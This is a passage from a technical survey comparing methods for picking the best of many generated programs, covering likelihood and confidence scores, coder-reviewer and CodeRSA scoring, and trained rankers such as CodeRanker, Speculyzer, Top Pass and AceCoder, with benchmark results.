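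The Codex experiment showed no such collapse at 100 samples, possibly because Chen and colleagues stopped generation as soon as Codex began a new function, class, comment, top-level condition or print statement. This would have cut off some of the repetitive endings that inflate the mean.

Ranking by likelihood may beat random choice and still not beat a single program from greedy decoding. *DOCE* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) sampled 50 candidates per task from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct. On HumanEval+, random choice scored 30.2 percent, and ranking by length-normalized likelihood, which gives the same order as mean log-probability, scored 38.7. Greedy decoding scored 39.0. On a cleaned-up version of MBPP with extra tests, ranking scored 42.6 percent and greedy decoding 44.8. Ranking beat greedy decoding only on LiveCodeBench, by 16.3 to 13.4 percent.

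The oracle figures on the three benchmarks were 76.2, 72.0 and 44.1 percent, so selecting by likelihood achieved about 18, 2 and 10 percent of the possible improvement. The team sampled at temperatures of 1.6 and 1.2, which may have been too high for this method.

### A larger test in decompilation

The broadest recent comparison of selectors comes from decompilation, which turns a compiled program back into source code. Security analysts use it to study malware whose source code they don't have. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) had two specialized models write 100 candidates per function at a mix of temperatures, then applied 18 selectors to the same candidates.

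The functions came from a C translation of HumanEval and from ExeBench, a collection of real C functions from GitHub. The models received either assembly (a readable form of machine code) or the rough source code produced by Ghidra, a conventional decompiler. In the table, "consensus" means choosing the candidate that agrees most with the rest of the pool. The last column is the share of headroom that perplexity recovered.

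| Benchmark and input | Random | Perplexity | Consensus | Running the code | Oracle | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Ghidra | 68.2% | 73.3% | 71.6% | 70.8% | 92.7% | 21% |
| HumanEval, assembly | 47.0% | 55.0% | 51.9% | 51.8% | 80.4% | 24% |
| ExeBench, Ghidra | 69.5% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 86.3% | 86.8% | 5% |
| ExeBench, assembly | 59.4% | 65.1% | 62.3% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 35% |

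The gap between random choice and the oracle ranged from 16.3 to 33.4 points. Among selectors that didn't run code, perplexity was the best in three of the four settings, but it never recovered much more than a third of that gap. Most measures of textual similarity did no better than random choice. When a majority vote included programs that didn't compile, its accuracy on ExeBench fell to 37 percent with Ghidra input and 15 percent with assembly.

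On ExeBench, choosing a program by running the candidates came within half a point of the oracle. But this method used input-output pairs from the benchmark's own test setup, which an analyst studying an unknown binary would rarely have.

All these percentages leave out functions for which no candidate compiled. The exclusion hardly affects the HumanEval results, but on ExeBench it removed 226 of 1,000 functions with Ghidra input and 572 with assembly. The 75.7 percent oracle figure in the last row equals only about 32 percent of the original 1,000 functions.

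Perplexity did poorly on ExeBench with Ghidra input. Mächtle and colleagues suggest that this is because real projects contain unfamiliar helper functions, which made the probabilities less informative. But perplexity recovered its largest share of the headroom on ExeBench with assembly input, where the functions come from the same source. The two settings used different models and kept different subsets of functions, and either difference could matter as much as unfamiliar code.

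Another result gives the explanation some support. On binaries deliberately scrambled to resist analysis, extra training on similar binaries raised accuracy from 58.1 to 77.1 percent when programs were selected by perplexity, but only from 79.5 to 88.8 percent when they were selected by running the code. Familiarity with such binaries may have made the model's probabilities more informative, although the training also improved the pools of samples.

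Names are another likely source of error. The team gave the models the correct source code up to each token and checked whether their top prediction matched the next one. It did for 87.4 percent of operators, but only 76.3 percent of identifiers such as variable names. An improbable variable name lowers mean log-probability as much as an equally improbable operator, even though renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what the program does. The effect is probably stronger in decompilation than in ordinary code generation, because compilation discards many names.

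*Decaf* (2026) also found that, on one set of synthetic programs, ranking decompilations by length-normalized log-probability produced more working code than a method that used feedback from a compiler and a neural network.

### When wrong programs get high probabilities

Rathnasuriya and Yang used AUC to measure how well perplexity separates passing from failing programs. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing program has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen passing one, so a useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, perplexity scored 0.62 to 0.67 on HumanEval+ and 0.52 to 0.62 on MBPP+. These figures come from comparing programs written for different tasks, so they partly reflect which tasks are difficult. Best-of-N selection compares programs for the same task, where perplexity could do better or worse.

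The averages were very close. On HumanEval+, CodeLlama gave the tokens of its correct programs an average probability of 0.962, compared with 0.956 for its incorrect ones. A score can instead use only the least probable tokens, since one doubtful token can break a program. One score in *Functional Entropy* (2026) is the probability of the single least likely token. Rathnasuriya and Yang instead averaged the lowest tenth of the token probabilities. This widened CodeLlama's gap on HumanEval+, with averages of 0.703 for correct programs and 0.651 for incorrect ones, but the two groups still overlapped heavily.

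On BigCodeBench, the relationship reversed for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. For each model, none of the 10 percent of programs with the highest average probability were correct, although 6.5 percent of CodeLlama's programs and 8.2 percent of Qwen2.5-Coder's were correct overall. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since each top group contained about 114 programs. But the low pass rates are odd, because Galanti and colleagues measured 47.9 percent for a Qwen2.5-Coder model of the same size on most of the same tasks. If prompt or formatting problems caused many of the failures, the high-probability programs may have had routine faults rather than subtle errors.

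Training can also change what the score means. After instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests), OpenCoder gave the tokens of its failing MBPP+ programs an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.87, but the score became no better at separating them from correct programs. For DeepSeek-Coder, AUC rose from 0.44 to 0.57, so higher probability went from being slight evidence against a program to slight evidence for it. A selector tuned on one version of a model may therefore fail on the next. Calibration, which converts scores into estimated chances of being correct, won't fix this if it keeps the scores in the same order, because best-of-N selection depends only on that order.

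### Confidence scores and reasoning models

Newer scores use the generator's whole probability distribution at each step, not just the probability of the token it drew. Kang and colleagues define self-certainty as

$$-\frac{1}{nV} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\bigl(V \cdot p(j \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\bigr),$$

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The score is zero if every token is equally likely and rises as the distribution concentrates on a few tokens. On LiveCodeBench, selection by self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and improved with N. But the comparison with perplexity was on mathematics problems, so it doesn't show that self-certainty is the better score for code.

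Reasoning models complicate this further because they write a long trace of intermediate thinking before the program. If the trace has 9,700 tokens and the program 300, the program accounts for only 3 percent of the tokens in an average over the whole output. Averaging over the program alone avoids this, but Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* that tokens after the trace can have artificially high probabilities because they mostly restate a conclusion the model has already reached. A program that faithfully carries out a bad plan could then score as well as one that carries out a good plan.

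Kong and colleagues tested confidence scores on LiveCodeBench with pools of 64. Their version of self-certainty uses only the five most probable tokens at each step. They also propose consilience, which is the average confidence near the end of the trace minus three times the average near the beginning. They subtract early confidence because, on a hard problem, early uncertainty may mean that the model is exploring several approaches instead of committing to the first.

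| Generator | Random | Self-certainty | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.7% | 64.5% | 69.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 47.8% | 54.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct | 55.3% | 53.2% | 58.7% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse than random selection for the instruction-tuned Qwen model and two of the three reasoning models. Across all problems, GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers had higher average confidence than its incorrect ones. On problems it solved less than 20 percent of the time, the incorrect answers had higher average confidence, and some had extremely high scores. Even a few such answers can mislead a selector that always picks the highest score. When average confidence was used to select among GPT-OSS-20B's answers, accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply as the pool grew towards 128.

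Consilience beat random choice for all four generators, but the evidence for it is limited. Kong and colleagues chose its settings using the Qwen model on this benchmark, so its Qwen result is not an independent test. When they scored GPT-OSS-120B's whole output instead of just its reasoning trace, accuracy fell to 62.2 percent, below random choice.

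## Coder-reviewer scoring

Mean log-probability measures how likely a program is given the task. A score can also measure how likely the task description is given the program. A reader could guess most of the description of `longest` from a correct version, but almost none of it from a function that does nothing. Coder-reviewer scoring multiplies the two probabilities, which helps it reject programs that would be likely answers to almost any task.

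### Back-translation in the Codex paper

Chen and colleagues had already tried the reverse direction on its own. To describe the intent behind generated code, they trained a model called Codex-D to write docstrings, the descriptions at the top of Python functions. Each training example contained a function's header, then a reference solution, then the docstring. The team graded 1,640 of the model's docstrings by hand, ten for each HumanEval task, and judged 20.3 percent correct. The most common faults were leaving out an important detail, such as the need to round to two decimal places, and inventing a task from the function's name.

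Back-translation uses Codex-D to rank programs, scoring each candidate y by p(x | y), the probability that Codex-D assigns to the real docstring x given y. On HumanEval, this beat choosing at random but didn't beat ranking by mean log-probability. Chen and colleagues write that the heuristic "appears to overfit quickly", which presumably means that accuracy stopped rising, or fell, after fairly few samples. They don't investigate why, but a larger pool of samples may be more likely to contain a wrong program that makes the docstring easy to predict.

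### Multiplying the two probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, made two changes. They got both probabilities from the generator itself, by prompting it differently instead of training a second model, and they combined them:

$$s(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x \mid y).$$

The first part is the coder term and the second is the reviewer term, after the practice of having one programmer check another's work. By Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)/p(y)$, so

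$$s(x, y) = 2\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) + \log p(x).$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest of the score is twice the coder term minus log p(y), the log-probability of the program when no task is given. A generic program has a high p(y), so the subtraction lowers its score more.

The reviewer term is also closely related to pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the program becomes once the task is known:

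$$\log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x).$$

Ranking by the reviewer term alone is therefore the same as ranking by mutual information. Zhang and colleagues place their score in a family called maximum mutual information, which dialogue researchers had used to avoid bland replies:

$$(1-\alpha)\log p(y \mid x) + \alpha \log p(x \mid y).$$

A weight α of 0 gives the coder term, 1 gives the reviewer term, and 0.5 gives the same ranking as the product.

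Here is an invented example with three candidates for `longest`, and log p(x) is −62. The first candidate contains only `pass`, Python's statement for doing nothing.

| Program | Coder term | Reviewer term | Sum | log p(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pass` | −5 | −60 | −65 | −7 |
| Returns the alphabetically last string | −9 | −48 | −57 | −23 |
| Correct program | −12 | −38 | −50 | −36 |

The coder term ranks the stub first because `pass` is short and common. But knowing the task makes the stub only about 7 times as likely, compared with about 26 billion times for the correct program. The sum therefore ranks the correct program first, unless the weight α is below about 0.24.

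The derivation assumes that both probabilities come from one consistent distribution, which two separate prompts don't guarantee. Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring programs by $\log p(y \mid x) - \alpha \log p(y)$, estimating $p(y)$ by deleting the docstring from the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this score is equivalent to the product when α = 0.5. With a later Codex model, however, choosing programs by this score solved 55.3 percent of HumanEval tasks, while choosing by the product solved 56.7 percent. The algebra explains well why generic programs rank lower, but it only approximately describes what a prompted model computes.

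### From prompts to a ranking

The system first samples the programs, at temperature 0.4 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. It then discards degenerate ones: empty programs, functions that contain only `return` or `pass`, and programs so repetitive that standard compression shrinks them more than fourfold. In Python programs it also deletes comments and docstrings, blanks out printed messages, and gives every function the same name, because a function named `longest` would make the description easier to predict regardless of what its code did.

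To get the reviewer term, the system reverses the prompt. It puts the generated function first, then a request to write a docstring for it, then the header again with the original docstring. It runs the model on this text and adds up the log-probabilities of the docstring's tokens. If the prompt includes solved examples, the system also reverses the order within each example.

The normalized version divides the coder term by the number of tokens in the program and the reviewer term by the number in the instruction. Every candidate for a task has the same instruction, so the second division doesn't change how the reviewer term ranks them. It only puts that term on a scale similar to the coder term's. Zhang and colleagues kept the weight α at 0.5 throughout. Searching for the best weight usually added less than a point, even though they searched on the same problems they used for evaluation.

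"Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation" tests whether the product of the coder and reviewer scores is needed by planting three bad programs among real samples: a bare `return`, fifty print statements, and a comment that repeats the instruction. The summed coder term favoured the first, the mean coder term favoured the second, and the reviewer term favoured the third. The products were much less prone to each error, but they still benefited from cleaning. Without it, the unnormalized product lost 3.5 points on HumanEval and 3.9 on MBPP-S, a cleaned-up version of MBPP.

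### Results on six datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from the Codex, InCoder and CodeGen families. They used HumanEval, two versions of MBPP, Plotting (155 questions about a Python charting library), Spider (database queries) and NL2Bash (shell commands). NL2Bash scores measure textual overlap with a reference command, not whether the generated command works.

The table gives results for the strongest generator, Codex002, with 25 candidates per task. "Execution" is minimum Bayes risk selection, which runs the candidates and picks the one whose outputs agree most with the others.

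| Dataset | Random | Coder (sum / mean) | Reviewer | Product (sum / normalized) | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting | 57.6 | 57.7 / 59.4 | 65.2 | 58.3 / 68.0 | 60.9 |
| HumanEval | 49.2 | 45.1 / 60.2 | 61.2 | 56.7 / 62.5 | 50.5 |
| MBPP-S | 58.8 | 59.8 / 60.5 | 59.5 | 64.4 / 61.6 | 63.9 |
| MBPP | 58.1 | 60.2 / 60.7 | 66.9 | 66.4 / 66.2 | 63.0 |
| Spider | 65.2 | 74.1 / 69.9 | 67.5 | 74.5 / 71.0 | 75.2 |
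| NL2Bash | 60.0 | 57.4 / 61.3 | 63.3 | 61.9 / 63.7 | 57.4 |

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the product beat the coder term when each was used in its better version, with or without normalization. The five exceptions all involved CodeGen models. This comparison uses whichever version did better, but a user has to choose before seeing the results. The better choice can depend on the dataset, since Codex002 needed normalization on HumanEval but did better without it on MBPP-S.

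The reported gain of up to 17 points appears to be for the smallest InCoder model on Plotting, where accuracy rose from 11.0 to 27.9 percent. The reviewer term alone reached 30.3 percent, so multiplying by the coder term lowered accuracy. On HumanEval, coder-reviewer scoring improved Codex002's accuracy by only 2.3 points over mean log-probability.

These results also depend on running code, because the team first removed every program that crashed. Without that filter, the HumanEval figures for Codex002 were 53.4 percent for the reviewer term, 56.5 for mean log-probability and 57.8 for the normalized product. The reviewer term alone was weaker than mean log-probability, as Chen and colleagues also found for scoring in the reverse direction, and combining the two gained 1.3 points over mean log-probability.

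A version of the product was the best method in 62.5 percent of the combinations, compared with 20.8 percent for minimum Bayes risk selection. The latter was hampered on HumanEval by having only one test input per task, taken from the docstring. On MBPP-S, where Zhang and colleagues considered the inputs better, minimum Bayes risk selection beat the product for CodeGen-16B by 53.5 to 47.4 percent.

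Sampling more programs did little harm to the product's accuracy in these experiments. For Codex002, the summed coder term began to lose accuracy after five or ten samples on all three datasets plotted, while the product was steadier up to about 50. The paper also compares 100 candidates with 25 on HumanEval and MBPP-S, using three generators and both versions of the product. Accuracy was higher with 100 in 10 of the 12 cases, by up to 4.4 points, and lower in two, by less than a point.

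### Later tests

*Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (To, Nguyen and Bui, 2023) applied coder-reviewer scoring to three newer generators, with 100 samples per task at temperature 0.8.

| Generator | HumanEval: random / greedy / coder-reviewer | MBPP-S: random / greedy / coder-reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-15B | 45.2 / 50.6 / 49.4 | 45.7 / 51.3 / 52.5 |
| StarCoder | 32.6 / 39.6 / 38.7 | 39.3 / 45.9 / 49.5 |
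| CodeGen2.5-Instruct | 26.7 / 28.1 / 45.6 | 34.6 / 42.9 / 52.7 |

In To and colleagues' experiments, coder-reviewer scoring always beat random choice, but on HumanEval a single greedily decoded program did slightly better for two of the three models. CodeT, which uses model-written tests, beat coder-reviewer scoring in all six cases. To and colleagues didn't report results for the coder term alone, so we can't tell how much the reviewer term contributed.

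*Explain-then-Translate* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) adapted the score to choose among explanations instead of programs. GPT-3.5 wrote 20 explanations of a Python program, and a weighted two-way score selected the one to use when translating the program into another language. For short explanations, this raised accuracy from 83.0 to 85.4 percent for Java and from 41.1 to 43.5 percent for Racket, a much rarer language. When the team generated new translations from the selected explanations, the Java gain held up, but Racket accuracy fell to 40.7 percent. Perfect selection would have reached 93.7 percent for Java and 70.2 percent for Racket.

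### CodeRSA and competing descriptions

Multiplying the coder and reviewer likelihoods can still select a program that is too generic. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) describes an MBPP+ task that asks for the product of the first even and first odd numbers in a list. One of Llama-3-8B's candidates simply multiplied two numbers named `even` and `odd`. Its coder term was −23.1, compared with −36.7 for a correct program. The reviewer term favoured the correct program, −36.2 against −46.9, but not by enough to outweigh the coder term. With weights summing to 1, a reviewer weight above about 0.56 would have reversed the choice.

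Cao and colleagues propose an alternative, CodeRSA, based on the Rational Speech Act framework, a theory of conversation in which a listener considers what else the speaker could have said. For example, the listener can assume that someone who wanted two numbers multiplied would be unlikely to mention the first even number in a list.

CodeRSA has the model write a new instruction for each of ten candidates, describing what the code actually does. It then compares the candidates in pairs. Let $L(I, c)$ be the model's score for candidate c under instruction I, with $I_0$ the original instruction and $I_j$ the one written for candidate $c_j$. Candidate $c_i$ beats $c_j$ if

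$$[L(I_0, c_i) - L(I_j, c_i)] - [L(I_0, c_j) - L(I_i, c_j)] > 0.$$

Each bracket measures how much better a candidate fits the original instruction than it fits its rival's description. The generic multiplier fits many descriptions, so it won only four of its nine comparisons, while the correct program won all nine. The final score puts each candidate's share of wins and a measure of its overall fit to the instructions on a common scale, then adds them.

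Cao and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on three benchmarks, with five sets of candidates for each combination. Their coder and coder-reviewer scores are unnormalized. On HumanEval+, the results were:

| Generator | Random | Coder | Coder-reviewer | CodeRSA | Headroom recovered (coder-reviewer / CodeRSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 34.3% | 40.2% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 31% / 41% |
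| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 49.9% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 8% / 32% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 71.2% | 73.5% | 75.2% | 76.8% | 22% / 31% |
| Llama-3-70B | 47.4% | 52.2% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 25% / 39% |

Across the 12 combinations, coder-reviewer scoring beat the coder term in nine, tied in one and lost in two, with an average gain of only 0.8 points. Its worst result was on MBPP+ with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, where it scored 69.6 percent, compared with 77.6 for the coder term and 74.3 for random choice. It won as often as it lost against the stronger token-consensus score from Jain and colleagues, which doesn't need a reversed prompt.

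CodeRSA had a higher average than coder-reviewer scoring in all 12 combinations, and a higher average than the consensus score in 10. Its advantage over coder-reviewer scoring was statistically significant for all five candidate sets in only two combinations, and for none of the sets in three. CodeRSA also needs a lot of computation, since ten candidates and eleven instructions require 110 scores. On MBPP+ it took 3.16 seconds per task, compared with 0.42 for coder-reviewer scoring. The computation grows with the square of the pool size. The largest pool tested had 20 candidates, so there is no evidence about how CodeRSA behaves at large N.

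### Objections to the reviewer term

The same model supplies both terms, so the reviewer can repeat the coder's misunderstanding of a task, just as tests written by the generator can. This is plausible, but none of these studies includes a deliberate misreading to test it. The closest evidence is a small check in which Cao and colleagues had Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score each other's candidates with CodeRSA. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction. This suggests that a second model of this kind adds little independent judgment, though it could also mean that shared misreadings are uncommon.

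Small bugs are probably a bigger problem. A version of `longest` that crashes on an empty list still looks like a function for finding the longest string, so the docstring remains easy to predict. The reviewer term is better suited to catching programs that do the wrong task than programs that attempt the right task but contain bugs. The studies don't separate these two kinds of error, but Codex-D tends to omit important details, which suggests that models can overlook the details that make a program wrong.

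A program can mislead the score by copying the instruction, a weakness Zhang and colleagues tested with their planted comment. Deleting comments removes the most obvious way to do this, but a program could still repeat the instruction in its variable names. Whether this misleads the score often enough to matter is untested.

Chat-tuned models are awkward to use for reverse scoring because they are trained to answer users' instructions rather than predict them. Cao and colleagues dropped Llama-2-70b-chat from an early experiment partly because its probability estimates were poor. The MBPP+ result for Qwen2.5-32B-Coder is consistent with this problem, but the same model gained from the reviewer term on HumanEval+, and no experiment compares base and chat-tuned versions of one model. Tang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the explanations and CodeGen2 to compute the probabilities. When they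 had GPT-3.5 do the scoring directly, it did no better than random choice.

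## Trained rankers and outcome reward models

Likelihood scores come from a model trained to predict text, so they track correctness only to the extent that probable programs are correct. An outcome reward model is instead trained on programs that have passed or failed tests. It takes a task and a finished program and outputs a score for ranking the candidates. It needs tests only during training, which helps when a new task has no tests, when the project around the program is too unfinished to run, or when running unknown code would be dangerous.

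### Turning test results into a score

To build a learned verifier, a developer collects tasks that have tests and has a generator write many programs for each task. The developer runs the programs on the tests and uses the results to label each one correct or incorrect, then trains a second network on the labelled programs. This network is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score.

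One way to train it is as a classifier. The network outputs a probability p that program y is correct for task x, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\bigl[z \log p(x,y) + (1-z)\log(1-p(x,y))\bigr],$$

where z is 1 if the program passed its tests and 0 if it failed. A correct program costs 0.11 if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the network gives it 0.1.

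The alternative is to train on pairs of programs for the same task, one better than the other. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to estimate players' strengths from match results, turns a difference in scores into the probability that the better program wins:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Training minimizes $-\log P(y^+ \succ y^-)$, averaged over the pairs. If candidate 1 for `longest` scores 3 and candidate 2 scores 1, the model gives candidate 1 an 88 percent chance of being the better program. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Score differences are enough to choose among programs for one task, but no fixed score means "probably correct", so the system can't easily reject every program in a pool.

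A classifier's scores do have such a meaning, but the classifier can lower its loss partly by learning which tasks are hard, since most programs for a hard task are wrong. Learning this does not help it choose between two programs for the same task, and does not lower the pairwise loss.

### How weak tests mislead a verifier

Both losses use the test results as labels, so the network learns to predict whether a program would pass the training tests. Suppose the tests for `longest` never include a tie. Candidate 2, which picks the wrong string in a tie, then counts as correct. Cross-entropy training raises its score along with those of the three correct programs. In pairwise training, it is labeled better than the candidates that crash on an empty list and never worse than a correct one. Training on more tasks won't help if their tests leave out the same kinds of input, because the errors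 don't cancel out.

*CodeScaler* gives an example from rStarCoder, a synthetic dataset. The task is to count certain arrangements of a flowerbed for values of n from 3 to 30, but the tests stop at 9. A program that tries every arrangement passes them all, although it would run out of time on larger inputs. The dataset's builders had a model write 16 solutions per problem and used agreement among them to decide which outputs were correct. The larger inputs, which would have exposed the slow program, are probably missing because too few solutions agreed on their outputs.

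### CodeRanker and the mistakes of different generators

Early rankers of this kind judged solutions to mathematics problems. In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to general Python programs. Their system, CodeRanker, uses CodeBERT, a small code model with 125 million parameters. For each training task in APPS, they sampled 100 programs from each of four generators and ran the task's tests on them.

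Wrong programs outnumbered correct ones by about 5 to 1 for Codex and by more than 30 to 1 for the smallest generator. Labeling programs only as correct or wrong therefore gave the ranker few successes to learn from, so the team also recorded how each program failed. One version of CodeRanker predicts whether a program is correct, crashes, or runs but gives a wrong answer. Others predict the kind of crash, the line that caused it, or how the output was wrong, such as a list of the wrong length. All versions rank candidates by the probability of "correct". The three-way version worked best for Codex. The version trained only on correct-or-wrong labels did noticeably worse than the others, especially with small generators.

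The table shows results for Codex with 100 candidates per task.

| Benchmark and temperature | Random | CodeRanker | Oracle pass@100 | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS test tasks, 0.8 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 24.1% | 3% |
| HumanEval, 0.8 | 26.3% | 32.3% | 88.4% | 10% |
| HumanEval, 0.2 | 35.2% | 42.7% | 69.5% | 22% |
| MBPP, 0.8 | 36.4% | 41.8% | 84.8% | 11% |
| MBPP, 0.2 | 47.2% | 46.8% | 70.0% | −2% |

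Inala and colleagues also report a much larger gain, from 26 to 39.6 percent, on a validation set limited to tasks where Codex had written at least one correct program, so a correct choice was always available.

CodeRanker was better at spotting crashes than wrong logic. On MBPP at temperature 0.8, the share of selected programs that ran without an error rose from 74.8 to 93.2 percent, while the share that were correct rose by only 5.4 points. An undefined variable can be found from the program's text alone, but detecting that a loop stops one step early requires working out what the program does.

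This may also explain why a ranker trained on one generator can do badly on another. About 59 percent of the wrong training programs from GPT-Neo 125M, the smallest generator, crashed, compared with 44 percent for Codex. The mistakes in the small model's training data are therefore mostly crashes, while Codex's wrong programs more often run and return the wrong answer. When Inala and colleagues tested every combination of ranker and generator, rankers trained on a single generator's programs did best on that generator and worst on generators of a very different size. Pooling all four datasets gave the best results overall, though that ranker also had much more training data.

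### Speculyzer and calibrated probabilities

CodeRanker always returns a program, even when every candidate is wrong. *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (Li, Key and Ellis, 2022) describes Speculyzer, a system designed to be able to decline to answer. Unlike CodeRanker, Speculyzer runs the programs. For each task, a Codex model writes 100 programs and also writes checks for them. Some checks are ordinary tests with an input and an expected output, and others are relations such as "the output list is as long as the input list".

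A small logistic regression then estimates the probability that each program is correct. Its inputs are the share of tests the program passes, the share of relations it satisfies, the number of other candidates with the same results, the program's mean log-probability, and the rank of each of these within the pool. The team fitted the weights by minimizing cross-entropy on some of a benchmark's tasks and evaluated them on others.

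The estimates were well calibrated, meaning that among programs given a probability of about 80 percent, about 80 percent were correct. Codex's own length-normalized token probabilities were much less well calibrated. With calibrated estimates, a user can set a threshold and have the system return nothing if no program reaches it. On HumanEval, one threshold eliminated wrong answers entirely, but Speculyzer then returned a correct program for only 44.4 percent of the tasks it could have solved, down from 93.4 percent without a threshold. When one answer in ten was allowed to be wrong, it solved 90.7 percent of them. On MBPP, the corresponding figure was 43 percent. The model had less help on MBPP because the descriptions don't include examples it can copy into its tests, as HumanEval's sometimes do.

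A calibrated score isn't necessarily useful for selection. If 40 percent of a generator's programs are correct, a verifier that gives every program a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them. Speculyzer's estimates were both calibrated and useful for selection. Choosing the program it rated most likely to be correct, out of 100 from the larger Codex model, solved 85.7 percent of HumanEval tasks, compared with 37.5 percent for random choice and 92.1 percent for the oracle. CodeT solved 74.8 percent, but that figure comes from the CodeT paper, which used different samples. On MBPP, Speculyzer's lead over CodeT was smaller, at 70.5 to 67.7 percent.

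Li and colleagues also used the probabilities to save money. They ran a smaller Codex model on each task first, and used the larger one only when the estimated probability was low. This roughly halved calls to the larger model while solving about as many tasks.

### Why a good average can hide a bad top choice

Researchers often judge a verifier by its ranking accuracy, the share of correct-wrong program pairs in which the correct program scores higher. Computed over all such pairs, ranking accuracy equals the AUC that Rathnasuriya and Yang used for perplexity. Speculyzer's reported AUC of 0.91 on HumanEval is instead the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scores got 0.15 on that measure, not the 0.5 expected for ranking accuracy.

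Best-of-N selection returns only the top-ranked program. Suppose a pool contains 10 correct and 190 wrong programs, and a verifier ranks one wrong program first, then all 10 correct ones, then the rest. It has ordered 99.5 percent of the correct-wrong pairs correctly, but the system still returns a wrong program. Classification accuracy can be even more misleading than pairwise accuracy. On the APPS test tasks, about 96 percent of Codex's programs were wrong, so a classifier that rejected every program would be about 96 percent accurate.

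At the same ranking accuracy, a ranker can also be much less likely to pick a correct program when there are more wrong ones to choose from. In one check, CodeScaler's ranking accuracy was 87.9 percent, and the average scores of correct and incorrect programs were 1.71 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with that gap, a single correct program would rank first 62 percent of the time against 7 wrong ones, but only about 17 percent against 199.

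In that check, CodeScaler's top choice from each group of eight was correct 79.8 percent of the time. But the paper doesn't give the rate for random choice, and the programs came from the same training run that supplied the reward model's training examples. In another check, AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.990 after the team added training examples whose code solved a different problem. The test set also contained such mismatches. Rejecting them raises AUC, but a generator's candidates are nearly always attempts at the right problem.

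Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Top Pass*, trained a ranker for the top of the list directly. A user who is willing to check k programs will find a correct one if the best-ranked correct program is above the k-th wrong one. Their loss therefore compares only high-scoring programs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{y^+ \in \text{top correct}} \; \sum_{y^- \in \text{top wrong}} \ell\bigl(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\bigr) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}.$$

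Here ℓ is a squared penalty that grows as a wrong program's score approaches or exceeds a correct one's, and λ is 0.3. On CodeContests, the first sum covers the best-scoring 90 percent of correct programs and the second the best-scoring 50 percent of wrong ones. This removes obviously bad programs from this part of the loss and leaves the convincing wrong ones. For example, one task asks whether a string consists of some other string written twice, and a well-written wrong program checks whether it contains such a repetition anywhere.

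With 200 candidates per task from the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, the results were as follows.

| Benchmark | Random | CodeRanker | Top Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 5.2% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| APPS | 17.3% | 19.1% | 20.4% |
| MBPP | 68.7% | 67.6% | 69.2% |
| HumanEval | 60.0% | 62.8% | 64.6% |

The paper emphasizes its CodeContests result, but that test set has only 165 tasks, so the lead over CodeRanker is four tasks. The lead also depends on the chosen shares of correct and wrong programs. The other 19 combinations that Lyu and colleagues tried scored between 7.3 and 8.5 percent. None was worse than CodeRanker, so the loss function probably helps, but by less than the four-task lead suggests. The gain on APPS is smaller but covers 5,000 tasks.

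Leaving out low-scoring "correct" programs may also protect against weak tests, since some of those programs are actually wrong. To check this, the team deleted tests from the training data until 30, 40 or 70 percent of the programs labelled correct were false positives. CodeRanker's accuracy fell until it was only slightly better than unranked ChatGPT samples, while Top Pass lost little. The protection works only if the ranker gives mislabelled programs low scores. A plausible program such as candidate 2 for `longest` might well score high and not be left out.

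### AceCoder: training on tests that models wrote

More recent reward models are much larger, and their developers have put more work into the training data. For *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini turn 124,000 existing coding questions into clearer ones and write about 20 tests for each. Because many of the tests were wrong, they had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, write a solution to each question and deleted every test that its solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,149 questions averaging about 16 tests each.

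If the stronger model misunderstands a question, the filter removes the correct tests and keeps those that share the model's mistake. With 16 candidates, filtering still raised the average accuracy of the selected programs from 45.2 to 47.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.6 to 57.6 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, although the Qwen model's accuracy on HumanEval+ fell by 3 points.

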